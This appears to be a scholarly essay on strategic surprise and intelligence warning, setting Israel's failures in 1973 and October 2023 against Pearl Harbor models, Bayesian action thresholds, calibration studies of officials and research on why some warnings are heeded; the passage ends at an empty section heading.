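The participants dispute what Zeira told his superiors, and why. He denied misleading them. Raz, in *The Voice is Dayan's Voice*, re-examines whether Zeira deliberately let Elazar and Dayan believe the devices were working, and how likely they were to have given any warning. Zeira also claimed that Marwan was a double agent who had planted the conception and then warned Israel too late. Bar-Joseph rejects this, and it is hard to see why Egypt would have had a double agent warn Israel at all before the attack. Bar-Joseph admits that Zeira's motives are "a mystery which is not likely to be fully solved".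 The Wilson Quarterly (2014), which quotes him, mentions a psychological study suggesting that Zeira had little tolerance for ambiguity and great confidence in Israel's military superiority.

The best evidence for Bar-Joseph is that people with much the same information disagreed at the time. Zamir and some of Zeira's own officers thought war likely, so the signals were clear enough for some people to read. Bar-Joseph's account explains the whole disaster less well. The Algemeiner's *The Yom Kippur War* (2020) argues that warning takes far more than a "golden piece of evidence" about the date, and that the General Staff and the politicians also failed to understand the kind of war Sadat had in mind. Chaim Bar-Lev, a former chief of staff, held that the Arabs surprised Israel only in their timing. Shlaim (1976), in *Failures in National Intelligence Estimates*, replies that Israel was arguably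 also wrong about the method and the place. A different head of Aman might have brought the call-up forward by several days, but Israeli tank crews would still have had no answer to the portable missiles that Egyptian infantry carried across the canal.

### Who knew about Hamas's plan

On 27 February 2025 the Israeli military published its own inquiries into the 2023 attack, in which Hamas killed about 1,200 people and abducted 251. Shin Bet, the domestic security service, published a summary of its findings a few days later. In November an expert panel led by Sami Turgeman, a retired general, reported on the quality of the military's inquiries after reviewing 25 of them and interviewing about 80 officials.

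Hamas began discussing a large-scale attack after its 2014 war with Israel, according to DW, and Yahya Sinwar developed the plan after he became its leader in Gaza in 2017. Israeli intelligence obtained an outline in 2018 and, in May 2022, a detailed version, which it called "Jericho Wall". The plan described a surprise assault on the Gaza Division, which guarded the border, and gave the positions of Israeli bases and communications hubs, but it did not give a date for the attack.

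Knowledge of the plan spread unevenly among Israeli commanders. On 27 July 2022 Yaron Finkelman, then head of the Operations Division, ordered war preparations based on it. Nothing came of the order, according to Zitun's *Military intelligence thought it 'knew everything'*. Ynetnews' *IDF operations chief left in the dark on Hamas' Oct. 7 plan* reports that Shlomi Binder, who ran the same division by October 2023, had never been briefed on the plan.

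Ynetnews' *'Jericho Wall'* adds that nobody told Herzi Halevi about the plan when he first visited Southern Command as chief of staff in January 2023. He learned of it only after the war began, although he had previously headed both Southern Command and military intelligence. Some senior officers who read the plan did not know that an earlier version had existed since 2018, and might have taken it more seriously if they had known that Hamas had been working on it for five years. In November 2022 a Southern Command paper of about 60 pages gave a single page to a large attack above ground, and called it a raid.

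What Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu knew about the plan is politically disputed. Jones and Pinfold, writing in early 2025, found no evidence that political leaders had heard of it, while Ynetnews reports that Netanyahu first received information about it in 2018. In February 2026 he published a 55-page account of the years before the attack. According to a Hebrew investigation for Ynet by Bergman and Robovitz (2026), he claims that officials misled him and hid critical intelligence from him. Bergman and Robovitz reply that the plan did reach him, and that the Mossad had judged that Hamas was not deterred.

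No independent inquiry has examined the political leadership, so the findings on politicians are much less secure than those on soldiers. Al-Monitor's *Israeli lawmakers advance October 7 inquiry opposed by Netanyahu* (2026) notes that Netanyahu long opposed such an inquiry. On 25 November 2026 a newly elected parliament voted 65 to 50 to give initial approval to a bill for a state commission. The Straits Times' *Israeli lawmakers advance Bill for Oct 7 attack commission inquiry* (2026) reports that the bill still needs three more readings.

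### The warnings from below

Most senior officers who discussed Jericho Wall thought it described a force that Hamas hoped to build one day. Only two or three noncommissioned officers in military intelligence insisted that Hamas could carry out the plan. The best known, whom the press calls V, served in Unit 8200, which intercepts communications. In an email in late September or early October 2023, she told senior intelligence officers that Hamas had trained for the plan and that it was "no longer a plan only on paper". *Political Priorities, Poor Intelligence Tradecraft, and the Suppression of Dissenting Views* (Hanauer and Connell, 2024) quotes the email at length.

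Lieutenant Colonel Aryeh Amidror, the Gaza Division's intelligence officer, had already dismissed her concerns as a "completely imaginary scenario". According to The Jerusalem Post's *High Court clears publication of identity of Gaza Division intelligence officer*, he answered her new warnings in late September by saying that a raid was unlikely and that they would discuss it after Sukkot, the festival that ended on the eve of the attack. Israel's High Court did not allow the press to name him until October 2026.

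The young women soldiers who watched the border through surveillance cameras also reported what they saw. One of them, Noa Melman, wrote three reports on unusual training close to the fence months before the attack. Others filmed Hamas fighters practising on mock-ups of Israeli tanks and border posts. Career officers said the exercises maintained skills and morale. Hanauer and Connell think military intelligence undervalued reports from women. Jones and Pinfold suspect the same but warn against making too much of it, because officers also dismissed the captured plan.

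According to Israel National News, Turgeman's panel found that the surprise did not result from a lack of intelligence, and that proper analysis of what the army already had could have led to an alert. One of the military's inquiries nevertheless states that nobody detected any sign of the attack in advance, "not even at the lowest intelligence level". This is defensible only if it means nobody predicted the date.

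### The belief that Hamas was deterred

Amidror's reply reflected what nearly all his superiors believed. After the war of May 2021, the army thought it had hurt Hamas badly enough to deter it, and that Sinwar wanted money and calm so he could govern. The Times of Israel's *Before Oct. 7, IDF probe shows, Hamas duped Israel* lists the other assumptions: that rockets were the main danger, that the border fence would stop any large infiltration, and that intelligence would give early warning if Hamas planned to start a war. The military investigators found no serious attempt over the years to question these beliefs.

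Government policy depended on the same belief. Israel let Qatar send millions of dollars to the Hamas administration in return for quiet, and Netanyahu preferred managing the conflict to resolving it. Jones and Pinfold argue that analysts deferred to assumptions set in the prime minister's office. It is hard to establish whether those assumptions began with the politicians or the analysts, because intelligence officers had also repeatedly assured the politicians that Hamas did not want a war.

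A study of captured documents, reported in Hebrew by Walla (2026), describes how Hamas planned to keep Israel convinced that the movement was deterred and preferred an economic arrangement. Hamas drew attention to the West Bank and used exercises to hide its preparations. Jones and Pinfold think that its members probably also said on the telephone what they knew Israeli listeners expected to hear. Itai Shapira, a former Israeli intelligence officer, writes for the Modern War Institute that deception works when it reinforces what the victim already believes, as Egypt's did in 1973.

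The belief also reduced the chance that anyone would find evidence against it. Because commanders thought Hamas was deterred, they reassigned collectors and troops to Iran, Lebanon and the West Bank. Unit 8200 concentrated on Hamas's senior leaders and, as a matter of policy, did not track its lower-ranking commanders, although hundreds of ordinary fighters would have to receive orders before any invasion. With fewer people listening, fewer alarming reports came in, which seemed to confirm that Hamas was deterred. Something similar happened in 1973. Aman did not expect a war, so it saw little reason to risk Zeira's devices, which were the source most likely to show that it was wrong.

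### The night of 6–7 October

The first signs came at about 9 p.m., according to JNS's *IDF presents internal probes of Oct. 7 failures*. Hamas was preparing rockets for launch, fighters were entering tunnels, and dozens of phones in Gaza were coming online with Israeli SIM cards. Ynetnews' *There were 5 warning signs the night before the Hamas invasion* reports that officers found a harmless explanation for each of the five signs that reached them. Leaks from a recent cabinet meeting had suggested that Israel might assassinate Hamas leaders, which would explain why Hamas was on alert. Shin Bet agents discounted the 45 SIM cards because a similar number had become active at the same time the year before, according to Michigan Public's *What went wrong?* (2025).

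At 1 a.m. Shin Bet reported that Hamas was making emergency preparations but did not seem to want an escalation. At 3.03 a.m. it told the other security services and the prime minister's National Security Council that several Hamas brigades were activating their phones, which "could point to Hamas offensive activity".

Finkelman, who now led Southern Command, held a conference call at about the same time with the commander of the Gaza Division and Shin Bet officers. Half an hour later he told senior officials that a surprise raid was possible. According to a Channel 12 report summarised by Israel National News, his main instruction was to raise readiness without moving tanks or scrambling aircraft, to avoid provoking Hamas. Halevi later adopted the same approach. Officers also feared that visible preparations would show Hamas that Israel had a source. At 4.30 Oded Basyuk, the head of operations,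 repeated that they needed to protect the source, and Shin Bet sent a small team south.

In July 2022 Finkelman had identified two errors that would let Hamas achieve surprise. Israel might mistake Hamas's preparations for an exercise, or for a precaution against an Israeli attack. Zitun cites the journalist Ronen Bergman's finding that Finkelman made both errors in the 3 a.m. call.

Halevi spent much of the night worrying about tunnels. He asked for a check of the underground barrier, and after the attack began, his first question to the division commander was about a tunnel. Hamas had used tunnels in earlier wars but did not use them to cross the border that morning. Halevi had never heard of Jericho Wall, the captured plan, so he could not use it to work out what else to look for.

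Several people who might have helped were absent from these calls. Aharon Haliva, the head of military intelligence, knew about the signs but did not join the assessment, and nobody briefed the commander of the air force. The offices of Netanyahu and the defence minister, Yoav Gallant, received word of the signs, but their military secretaries did not wake either man. When the attack began at 6.29, the Gaza Division had 671 soldiers in place, and 157 of them died. The investigators thought an alert would probably have gone out if one authority had seen all the information.

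The case therefore supports Dahl less clearly than it might seem to. The plan gave the place and the method, and the signs that night suggested the time, but nobody on the calls put them together. If someone had, Israel would have had tactical warning about as good as Marwan's. This was partly the distribution problem that Wohlstetter found in Washington in 1941, except that Halevi's subordinates had had nine months in which to tell him about the plan.

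### What the two failures had in common

The conception of 1973 could at least be checked, because it specified the weapons that Egypt was waiting for. It went out of date when Sadat decided to fight without them. The belief about Hamas had no such condition. Officers who held it took quiet as a sign that Hamas was deterred, training for an invasion as a way to keep up morale, and riots at the fence as bargaining for money. They never had to say what Hamas would do if they were wrong.

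Trust in technology did similar harm in both cases. Elazar and Dayan relied on listening devices that were not in use, and the commanders of 2023 relied on a fence designed to handle riots and delay small raids. The army reduced its border force because it trusted the fence. Jones and Pinfold report that the army had 32 battalions in the West Bank and only two around Gaza. Israel National News reports that Roni Numa, a retired general still investigating how the army handled Jericho Wall, said he was shocked to find serious people who thought speech-to-text software could replace Arabic experts.

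The contrary reports also stopped at nearly the same place in both years. Gedalia and Amidror were both lieutenant colonels, and each was the intelligence officer of a headquarters responsible for the front where the attack came. An officer in that post receives reports from the people closest to the enemy and decides what his commander reads, so one sceptic there can block a warning without anyone above him knowing it existed. But better officers in those posts might not have been enough, because in 1973 alarming evidence reached the top by several other routes and Zeira's view still prevailed.

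The Israeli army had not prepared in either year for its intelligence to be wrong. Its 1973 plan depended on 48 hours' notice, but the army got about ten. Before the 2023 attack, Southern Command's worst case was an incursion by about 70 attackers at two points. More than 5,000 crossed through 114 breaches, and the air force had no plan for repelling a large ground invasion.

These similarities count against Bar-Joseph's emphasis on personality. Zeira's intolerance of ambiguity cannot explain what other people did fifty years later, in a service that had studied his mistakes and had formal means of dissent. The army may have happened to promote several men like him, but it seems more likely that something about the institution produces the same behaviour in ordinary officers. Turgeman's panel listed a flawed organisational culture among its six causes, but the army still punished individuals.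 In November 2025 it released the former heads of intelligence, operations and Southern Command from reserve duty, according to DW.

### The reply that failure was inevitable

Someone who agrees with Betts that failures are inevitable can accept all these facts and still object that the beliefs had a good record. The conception correctly predicted that Egypt would not attack in 1971 or 1972, and the alarm of May 1973 also passed without an attack. Hamas stayed out of the fighting between Israel and Islamic Jihad in August 2022 and again in May 2023, as a deterred organisation would. Hindsight is also a problem, because nobody has published how many equally urgent emails from sergeants warned of attacks that never came.

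The 2023 evidence weakens the argument from past success. The Jerusalem Post reports that captured documents and prisoners showed Hamas had meant to attack in April 2022, October 2022 and April 2023, which Israel learned only during the war. Some of the quiet that seemed to prove deterrence was therefore Hamas postponing its attacks. Shin Bet treated the activation of SIM cards in the autumn of 2022 as a harmless precedent, but it happened in the same season as the planned October attack. No published finding connects the two, but the SIM cards may have been activated for an attack that Hamas then called off. This evidence shows that the officers' belief in deterrence was false, but it does not make them unreasonable, because they did not know about the postponements.

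The charge of hindsight is less convincing for some of the errors. V's warnings and the observers' reports all date from before the attack, though investigators picked them out afterwards. More importantly, several mistakes would have been mistakes even if Hamas had never crossed the border. A chief of staff ought to know about a captured plan to destroy one of his divisions, and somebody should have checked what became of Finkelman's order of July 2022. Whatever Egypt did next, Zeira was also wrong to withhold the Iraqi message and to leave his superiors unsure whether the devices were on.

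It is less clear that avoiding these errors would have prevented the surprise. The military investigators thought the army could have improved its readiness that night without exposing its sources, but claimed only that this might have disrupted the invasion. Halevi might not have acted on the plan even if he had read it in January 2023. As head of Southern Command in 2019, he had himself said that Hamas was moving towards an arrangement and calm.

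## How much ambiguous evidence justifies action

Bar-Joseph blames Israeli officers for doing too little about the evidence of 1973, while Wohlstetter is much more forgiving of the Americans in 1941. They were judging different evidence, but both accounts raise the question of whether a government has made a mistake if it does nothing about weak evidence and an attack follows. The answer depends on how far the evidence raises the probability of an attack, and on how probable an attack must be before a particular precaution is worth taking. Both are simple to calculate, but the numbers used are usually guesses.

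### Hits, misses and false alarms

Signal detection theory grew out of wartime work on radar, whose operators had to decide whether a faint mark on a screen was an aircraft. McClelland (2011), in *Use of Signal Detection Theory as a Tool for Enhancing Performance*, recommends it for scoring intelligence analysts. A warning before an attack is a hit, silence before an attack is a miss, and a warning when no attack is coming is a false alarm. An analyst's hit rate is the share of attacks she warns about, and her false alarm rate is the share of quiet periods in which she warns anyway.

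Evidence comes in degrees, so an analyst has to choose how strong it must be before she warns. Signal detection theory separates this choice from her sensitivity, which is how well she can tell a real danger from something that merely looks like one. Suppose she warns before 80 per cent of real attacks and in 10 per cent of quiet months. If she demands stronger evidence, she can cut her false alarm rate to 1 per cent, but she will then warn before only about 42 per cent of attacks. To catch 95 per cent of attacks, she would have to raise the alarm in nearly a third of quiet months. (These figures assume that the strength of her evidence follows a bell curve of the same width in quiet months and in months before an attack.) Her sensitivity is the same in all three cases, and she can raise it only with better sources or analysis.

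An inquiry into a disaster usually examines a single miss, which cannot show whether the analysts had poor evidence or were too reluctant to speak. The distinction matters for reform. McClelland suspects that a well-publicised error often changes only people's willingness to raise the alarm. In May 1987 an Iraqi fighter hit the American frigate *Stark* in the Persian Gulf with two missiles, killing 37 sailors. The crew had tracked the aircraft but had not judged it hostile. In July 1988 the cruiser *Vincennes* mistook an Iranian airliner for a fighter and shot it down, killing all 290 people aboard. McClelland thinks the first disaster probably made captains in the Gulf more willing to fire. Two incidents are weak evidence for that, but volunteers listening for a tone in static also become more or less willing to report one as the rewards and penalties change.

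### What one signal is worth

Bayes' rule, named after the English clergyman Thomas Bayes, gives the effect of a new piece of evidence on a probability. It is easiest to use with odds:

odds after the signal = odds before it × (chance of the signal if an attack is coming ÷ chance of it if not)

In the island republic example, the neighbour is really preparing to invade in one month out of a hundred. This 1 per cent is the base rate, the frequency of the danger before considering new evidence. Landing craft gather at the port opposite in 80 per cent of the months of real preparation, and in 10 per cent of other months, when the neighbour is only holding an exercise. The odds of an invasion start at 1 to 99. The craft are eight times as likely to appear if an invasion is coming, so their arrival changes the odds to 8 to 99, a probability of about 7.5 per cent.

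In 1,000 months, there will be 10 months of real preparation for an invasion, and landing craft will appear in 8 of them. The craft will also appear in 99 of the 990 quiet months. So of the 107 months in which the republic sees landing craft, 8 are dangerous, or about 7.5 per cent. Many people would guess a much higher figure, because they remember that the craft appear in 80 per cent of the months of real preparation and forget how rare invasions are.

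If hospitals along the neighbour's coast then begin to clear their beds, and this signal is as good as the first and independent of it, the odds rise to 64 to 99, or about 39 per cent. A third such signal would bring the probability to 84 per cent. But if the second report is a newspaper article based on the same photographs of the landing craft, the probability stays at 7.5 per cent. The article would have appeared whether or not an invasion was coming, so its ratio is 1. Most real signals fall between these cases. A large exercise might explain both the landing craft and the empty beds, so an analyst who treated them as independent would be too confident that an invasion was coming.

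An enemy can also weaken a signal by producing it in quiet times. If the neighbour sent its landing craft to the port in 70 per cent of quiet months, their arrival would raise the probability of attack from 1 per cent to just over 1.1 per cent. Copple describes how Egypt did something similar before the 1973 war by holding a yearly exercise beside the Suez Canal from the late 1960s.

The CIA experimented with this method during the Cold War. The analyst Jack Zlotnick, in *A Theorem for Prediction*, observed that evidence seldom settles a question and usually just makes a hypothesis such as surprise attack more or less probable. A later CIA paper, *Bayesian Analysis for Intelligence*, applied the rule to the Middle East and reported less satisfactory results there than in two simpler studies. One difficulty is that nobody has watched the republic's neighbour long enough to know the base rate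 of invasion. If the true base rate were 5 per cent, the same landing craft would mean a 30 per cent chance of invasion. Two analysts who agree about a signal can therefore disagree about the danger because they assume different base rates. Zeira's belief that Egypt would not fight without long-range aircraft amounted to assuming a very low one.

### The action threshold

Suppose that calling up the republic's reserves costs 1 unit, and that having them in place would avert a loss of 20 units if the invasion came. The republic pays the 1 unit whether or not there is an invasion. If *p* is the probability of one, the call-up averts an average loss of 20 × *p*. It is worth making when 20 × *p* is greater than 1, which means when *p* is above 1 in 20, or 5 per cent. In general:

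action threshold = cost of the measure ÷ loss it averts

When the landing craft appear, the probability of attack is 7.5 per cent, high enough that calling up the reserves on that signal alone is better than ignoring it. Over the 107 months in which the craft appear, the republic spends 107 units on call-ups and averts 160 in losses. But 99 of the 107 call-ups, more than 92 per cent, are false alarms.

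A minister who followed this policy would look incompetent if judged by how often he was right. He would forecast correctly in 90 per cent of the thousand months, while a minister who never called anybody up would be correct in 99 per cent. But the country would lose 200 units under the second minister, from ten unopposed invasions, and only 147 under the first, made up of 107 for call-ups and 40 for the two invasions not preceded by landing craft.

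In this example, therefore, doing nothing is a mistake at 7.5 per cent but not at 3 per cent, whether or not an invasion follows. Each precaution has its own threshold, so the same evidence can justify one and not another, as the invented costs below illustrate.

| Measure | Cost as a share of the loss averted | Action threshold | Evidence that is enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parking aircraft apart | 1/200 | 0.5% | None beyond the base rate (1%) |
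| Calling up the reserves | 1/20 | 5% | One signal (7.5%) |
| Evacuating the port | 1/4 | 25% | Two independent signals (39%) |
| Attacking the landing craft first | 3/4 | 75% | Three independent signals (84%) |

Even with three signals, there would be about one chance in six that the republic had started a war with a neighbour that was holding an exercise.

### Acting now or waiting for more

The threshold is based on a choice between acting and doing nothing, but the minister can also wait for a second signal, and he should if waiting does no harm. Of the 107 months with landing craft, 8 are dangerous and 99 are quiet. A second signal would appear in about 6 of the dangerous months and 10 of the quiet ones. If he waited for it, he would call up the reserves about 16 times and avert 128 units of loss, for a net gain of 112, compared with 53 if he acted at once. A leader who asks for more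 evidence may therefore be right, even when the danger is already above the threshold.

Waiting usually does some harm. If late reserves can avert only half as much, the averted loss falls to 10 units and the threshold rises to 10 per cent. The evidence after the second signal still exceeds that threshold, but the net gain from waiting is about 48, slightly less than from acting at once. If late reserves can avert only a tenth as much, the threshold is 50 per cent, and two signals are no longer enough. The minister then has less reason to act than before, although his evidence is much better. George and Holl describe leaders who put off a decision until only drastic options remain and then doubt the warning again. The minister in this example can end up in the same position without deceiving himself.

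Early measures are valuable partly because they take few resources, so weaker evidence justifies them, and partly because they make it safer to wait. Suppose the republic could move its reservists' equipment to the coast when the landing craft appear, so that the men could still arrive in time if called up after a second signal. It would then gain 112 units instead of 53 over the same 107 months. It would be worth spending up to about half a unit on each move, half the expense of a full call-up. The same reasoning supports Wohlstetter's advice to prepare a range of smaller responses.

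### A model of the decision in 1941

In *Probabilistic Warnings in National Security Crises*, David Blum and Elisabeth Paté-Cornell applied a more elaborate version of this reasoning to Pearl Harbor. They imagined an analyst in the Navy's War Plans Division who starts work on 27 November 1941. Their model divides the Pacific into triangles and starts the Japanese carriers in home waters, where American intelligence had last located them. It then moves them in half-day steps towards one of six possible targets. Using documents from the time, they estimated an 85.5 per cent chance that the target was Manila Bay and a 9.5 per cent chance that it was Oahu, where Pearl Harbor is.

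The model's only new evidence each day is radio silence. It uses subjective estimates of how likely silence was: 80 per cent if the carriers were at home or far out in the ocean, 50 per cent if they were near any of the targets, and 20 per cent if they were off China or among Japan's central Pacific islands, where American listeners expected heavy traffic. As the silence continues, the model gives less weight to the carriers being near Manila and slowly gives more to Oahu. Layton did not give Oahu more weight when he interpreted the silence. Even so, on 6 December the model gives only a 2.5 per cent chance of an attack on Oahu within seven days.

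Blum and Paté-Cornell's model had already recommended an alert for Oahu on 2 December, when the probability of a strike was too small to show on the published graph. They assumed that the loss from an alert was one hundred-thousandth of the loss from a successful strike, so the model justifies an alert once the probability exceeds 0.001 per cent. It delays the alert until 2 December only because it counts each day's postponement as a saving, and it assumes that the forces on Oahu need two days to get ready.

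Blum and Paté-Cornell call these inputs illustrative, and say they found only the slightest evidence that American leaders held such values. The conclusion depends heavily on these inputs. If the burden of an alert had been 1 per cent of the loss, the threshold would have been 1 per cent, and the model's estimate on 5 December, a 0.5 per cent chance of attack within four days, would not have reached it. The true burden is hard to guess, since the alert might have had to last for weeks. The model is more persuasive as an argument that a commander should not prepare only for the most likely attack. Blum and Paté-Cornell assumed that a strike on Manila Bay would do a tenth as much harm as one on Oahu, so the expected loss was slightly greater at Oahu, although Manila was nine times as likely to be the target.

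The Army study that supplied most of the targets on the list did not mention Hawaii. Oahu was added because other documents warned that Japan might act "unpredictably". Leaving it out would have meant giving it a prior probability of zero, which Bayes' rule cannot raise, so an analyst who did so would never have received an alert for Oahu, however long the silence lasted. Schelling's complaint about a "poverty of expectations" therefore applies just as much to a government that uses Bayes' rule.

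### How well officials judge probabilities

A threshold is of little use to a leader whose advisers cannot say how likely an attack is. In *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think*, Friedman (2025) surveyed 1,894 military officers and civilian officials from more than forty countries to find out how well such people judge probabilities. They were students at four defence colleges, and about three-quarters were serving in the armed forces. Each participant estimated how likely each of 30 to 40 statements was to be true, such as whether NATO's members spend more on defence than the rest of the world combined. A smaller set of questions was about future events. The survey produced 63,130 judgments.

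Statements that the officials thought were 90 per cent likely to be true were true 57 per cent of the time, and those they thought were 10 per cent likely were true 32 per cent of the time. Even when they were completely certain, they were wrong more than a quarter of the time. Friedman scored each official by the average squared gap between the estimates and the truth, so lower is better. Someone who answered 50 per cent to every question would score 0.250. The officials averaged 0.280, and 68 per cent of them did worse than 0.250. The statements they thought likelier were true more often, but their overconfidence cancelled out the benefit of this knowledge.

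The errors were skewed. Friedman asked half of one group, for example, whether the Islamist group Boko Haram had killed more civilians than ISIS since 2010, and asked the other half whether ISIS had killed more than Boko Haram. The two average answers should add up to 100 per cent, but across 280 questions they added up to 110 per cent, which suggests that officials lean towards believing whatever possibility they are asked about.

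Training helped a little. Friedman had 689 participants spend about two minutes reading about how overconfident earlier groups had been. They scored 0.274, against 0.291 for 643 others who had not read it (lower is better). That is a good improvement for two minutes of reading, but the trained group would still have done better by answering 50 per cent to every question.

The officials were answering a quick survey, not preparing an estimate, and more careful work may be better. Friedman cites a study by David Mandel and Alan Barnes of 1,514 forecasts by Canadian intelligence analysts, which found the analysts underconfident. The survey's figures also do not carry over directly to warnings of war, because many of the survey's statements were true, whereas attacks are rare. Statements that officials called a "remote chance" were true 12 per cent of the time. That rate would be enough to justify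 the republic's call-up, but it may not hold for warnings of attack.

Analysts often avoid giving a probability. McClelland searched several years of unclassified American estimates and found that analysts seldom used even the approved words for likelihood, such as "probably" or "unlikely", and much more often wrote that something "could" happen. A minister cannot compare "could" with 5 per cent, and nobody can check afterwards whether such a statement was right.

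### What a false alarm costs

Besides the expense of the call-up, a false alarm can reduce the influence of the person who raised it, as it did Elazar's after the alert of May 1973. According to a note in *Analysis, War, and Decision*, the Israeli command thought an attack more likely that May than in October, when Elazar was right but could not persuade his colleagues.

On the republic's figures, his colleagues would have read too much into one false alarm. If the minister thinks landing craft are equally likely to be a useful signal or a worthless one, he should expect 92.5 per cent of the alerts they prompt to be false if the signal is useful, and 99 per cent if it is worthless. A single false alarm should therefore lower his confidence that the signal is useful only from 50 per cent to 48 per cent, and ten in a row should lower it to about a third. People do not usually reason like this,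 and a leader who expects to lose credibility has to include that loss when deciding whether to act. If the harm each false alarm did to the republic's future warnings were as great as the cost of the call-up, the threshold would rise from 5 per cent to about 9.5 per cent, and the landing craft alone would no longer justify calling up the reserves.

Some apparent false alarms are successes, because the warning led the attacker to call off the attack. The National Research Council's *Intelligence Analysis for Tomorrow* (2011) lists such self-defeating predictions among the obstacles to learning from experience. The alarm of May 1973 is hard to classify for this reason. Sadat had already decided to fight, so Elazar may have been right about the intention and wrong only about the date.

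Self-defeating warnings also distort the record a government would use to set its threshold. If the republic's call-ups deterred half of the invasions, officials would see 107 call-ups and 4 attacks. They would put the danger after a sighting of landing craft at 3.7 per cent, below the threshold of 5 per cent, and might abolish a policy that was working. They would need evidence from the other side, such as captured orders or the memoirs of the neighbour's generals, to discover their mistake.

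The American estimate of Iraq's weapons in 2002 erred in the other direction. The agencies concluded that Saddam Hussein was rebuilding his nuclear programme, partly because Iraq was importing aluminium tubes that could be used in centrifuges to enrich uranium. The tubes were for ordinary rockets. Friedman uses the case to illustrate the bias towards whatever possibility an analyst is examining. Analysts were asking how likely it was that Iraq was building a bomb, and the tubes were consistent with that. If they had also asked how likely Iraq was to buy such tubes for rockets, they would have seen that the purchase did much less to distinguish between the two explanations than they had assumed.

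McClelland thinks the agencies had become readier to raise the alarm because they had missed the attacks of 11 September 2001 the year before. Friedman's explanation does not need a previous disaster. Both could be true, and the published evidence does not distinguish between them. In *The Limits of Prediction*, the American intelligence analyst Bobby W. (2019) recalls that the official Senior Review Panel found a different bias in 1983. The panel blamed the worst past estimates on forecasts of a single outcome and on a "prejudice toward continuity". The two biases are opposite, but an analyst could reduce both by giving a probability for each of several outcomes.

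The decision to invade also required a judgment about the harm and expense of an invasion. Few responses to an ambiguous warning bring more of either, so the threshold for invading should have been very high. According to Friedman, senior members of the Bush administration made little systematic effort to assess the long-term risks, and assumed that American forces could easily stabilise the country. A leader who underestimates the harm and expense of a measure will set its threshold too low and act on evidence that does not justify it, even if his intelligence is accurate.

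### Planning without unambiguous warning

Copple makes a similar argument about military plans, many of which depend on a last, unmistakable warning that leaves enough time to move forces. She describes a meeting at which American officers spent more than 90 minutes trying to define "unambiguous warning" and disagreed more at the end than at the start. She thinks commanders should instead base their plans on ambiguous warning, judging by an adversary's posture and readiness to start a war.

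Her best evidence is from Ukraine, where the warning was unusually good. American and British intelligence warned of Russia's 2022 invasion about three months ahead, and Russia set up field hospitals near the border days before it attacked. Even so, the invasion surprised France and Germany, because their governments did not believe that Putin was serious. A signal that seems unmistakable to one government can remain ambiguous to another, partly because they start from different base rates.

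Copple is right about measures that take a long time to prepare, since a plan that needs four days' notice is useless if certainty comes only one day ahead. But she does not say how much ambiguous warning is enough to justify action, or consider the burden of responding to it repeatedly. The republic would see landing craft in 107 months out of 1,000, which is more than once a year. It could disperse its aircraft or move equipment to the coast that often. If it called up its reserves each time, employers and families would soon object, and the neighbour could exhaust the republic by sending a few landing craft across the bay.

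## What separates heeded warnings from ignored ones

An analyst whose evidence justifies a precaution still has to persuade somebody to take it. George and Holl attributed this difficulty mainly to leaders' reluctance to reopen a policy. Christoph Meyer, a political scientist in London, doubted that this was the whole explanation. King's College London's *When and why are warnings about violent conflict heeded?* (2019) recounts that he kept encountering the claim that leaders had disregarded good warnings before a disaster, most strikingly in Rwanda. He wondered whether the warnings had really been that good, and how an official was supposed to know which ones to believe.

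In *Warning about War* (2019), Meyer, De Franco and Otto studied warnings about the conflicts in Rwanda (1994), Darfur (2003–04), Georgia (2008) and Ukraine (2014) to find out why some warnings are heeded and others ignored.

### Warning as an attempt to persuade

The chapter *A Theory of Conflict Warning as Persuasion in Foreign Policy* (2019) treats a warning as an attempt to change somebody's mind. A warning can contain claims about knowledge, relevance and action. If an analyst tells an island republic's defence minister that a neighbouring country will probably land troops in April, she makes a claim about knowledge. She makes a claim about relevance if she says the republic would lose the port that handles most of its food, and a claim about action if she says a brigade on the coast by March would stop the landing. The minister can accept any of these claims and reject the others.

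A warning can succeed in stages, as the recipient first notices it, then accepts it, and then becomes willing to act on it. An official who believes a warning but cannot get his government to act has still been persuaded, although a study that looked only for preventive action would count the warning as ignored.

The concluding chapter, *When Are Warnings Heeded and What Can Warners Do?* (2019), names six factors that matter most. One is how hard the danger is to diagnose. Three concern the recipients: how much they have at stake politically in the country, how many other problems compete for their attention, and which policies they already favour. The last two are the ability and credibility of warners inside the government, and how actively a small group of well-regarded outside warners, such as journalists and aid organisations, takes up the matter.

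Meyer (2020), in *Warning About Conflicts and Pandemics*, turned the findings into advice. Effective warners tend to have a good record and know the decision-maker personally. They understand the decision-maker's agenda, share his broad political outlook and will take some professional risk to be heard. Meyer thinks experts don't fully appreciate how their warnings look to decision-makers. Unlike experts, who rarely receive warnings, ministers receive them constantly, usually with a request for money, and have learned to ask what the warner wants.

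Meyer found that warnings were too often vague or hedged. He wants warners to give the likelihood, timing and scale of what they expect, and to connect it with what the recipient already cares about. One of the most successful warnings in the research described both the human suffering and how the conflict would affect evangelical Christian voters and the leader's chances of re-election. Recipients also differ in the evidence they trust. Many foreign policy officials prefer a secret human source to an expert's reading of public material, while others prefer statistical models. Recipients also reason from the last similar case. Meyer thinks fresh memories of Kosovo helped governments act early against ethnic conflict in Macedonia in 2001.

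He advises warners to include measures that the recipient can take today. But they may lose credibility if they propose something that seems politically impossible, and if they propose only what seems possible, they may leave out the measure that would work.

Darfur is the book's example of a successful warning. *What Makes Individual Officials Persuasive Warners?* (2019) follows two officials in 2004, Andrew Natsios, who ran the American government's aid agency, and Mukesh Kapila, the senior United Nations official in Sudan. Kapila eventually went on BBC radio, at some risk to his career. Both men had standing and knowledge throughout, yet their influence varied over time and from one organisation to another. Credibility was necessary but not always enough, and they had to keep trying different routes until their audience was ready to listen. Even then, they succeeded only in drawing attention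 to a crisis already under way, after governments had failed to take preventive action in 2003.

The best evidence that a warning's success depends on its recipients comes from the 2008 war between Russia and Georgia. *Explaining Differences in Persuasiveness* (2019) traces how European Union member states received warnings of the war. The states belonged to one system and faced the same danger, so their differing responses had less to do with the evidence than with how threatening they already found Russia, what policy they favoured, and whether they suspected the warner of national bias. The chapter also compares warnings about two separatist regions of Georgia, a few months apart. Those about Abkhazia had some success, but those about South Ossetia, where the war began that August, had less.

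*Inside-Up Warnings within States and International Organisations* (2019) also makes a real comparison, covering the United States, Britain, Germany, the United Nations, the European Union and the OSCE, a European security organisation. All six had committed themselves to preventing conflict, so they should be the least likely to ignore warnings. Meyer's list of personal traits is less reliable. He drew it from a small number of officials in conflicts that did break out, so it can't show whether the same traits make a false warning persuasive. They probably do. The mistaken American estimate of Iraq's weapons in 2002 came from trusted insiders and suited its readers' policy.

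### Telling warnings from signs

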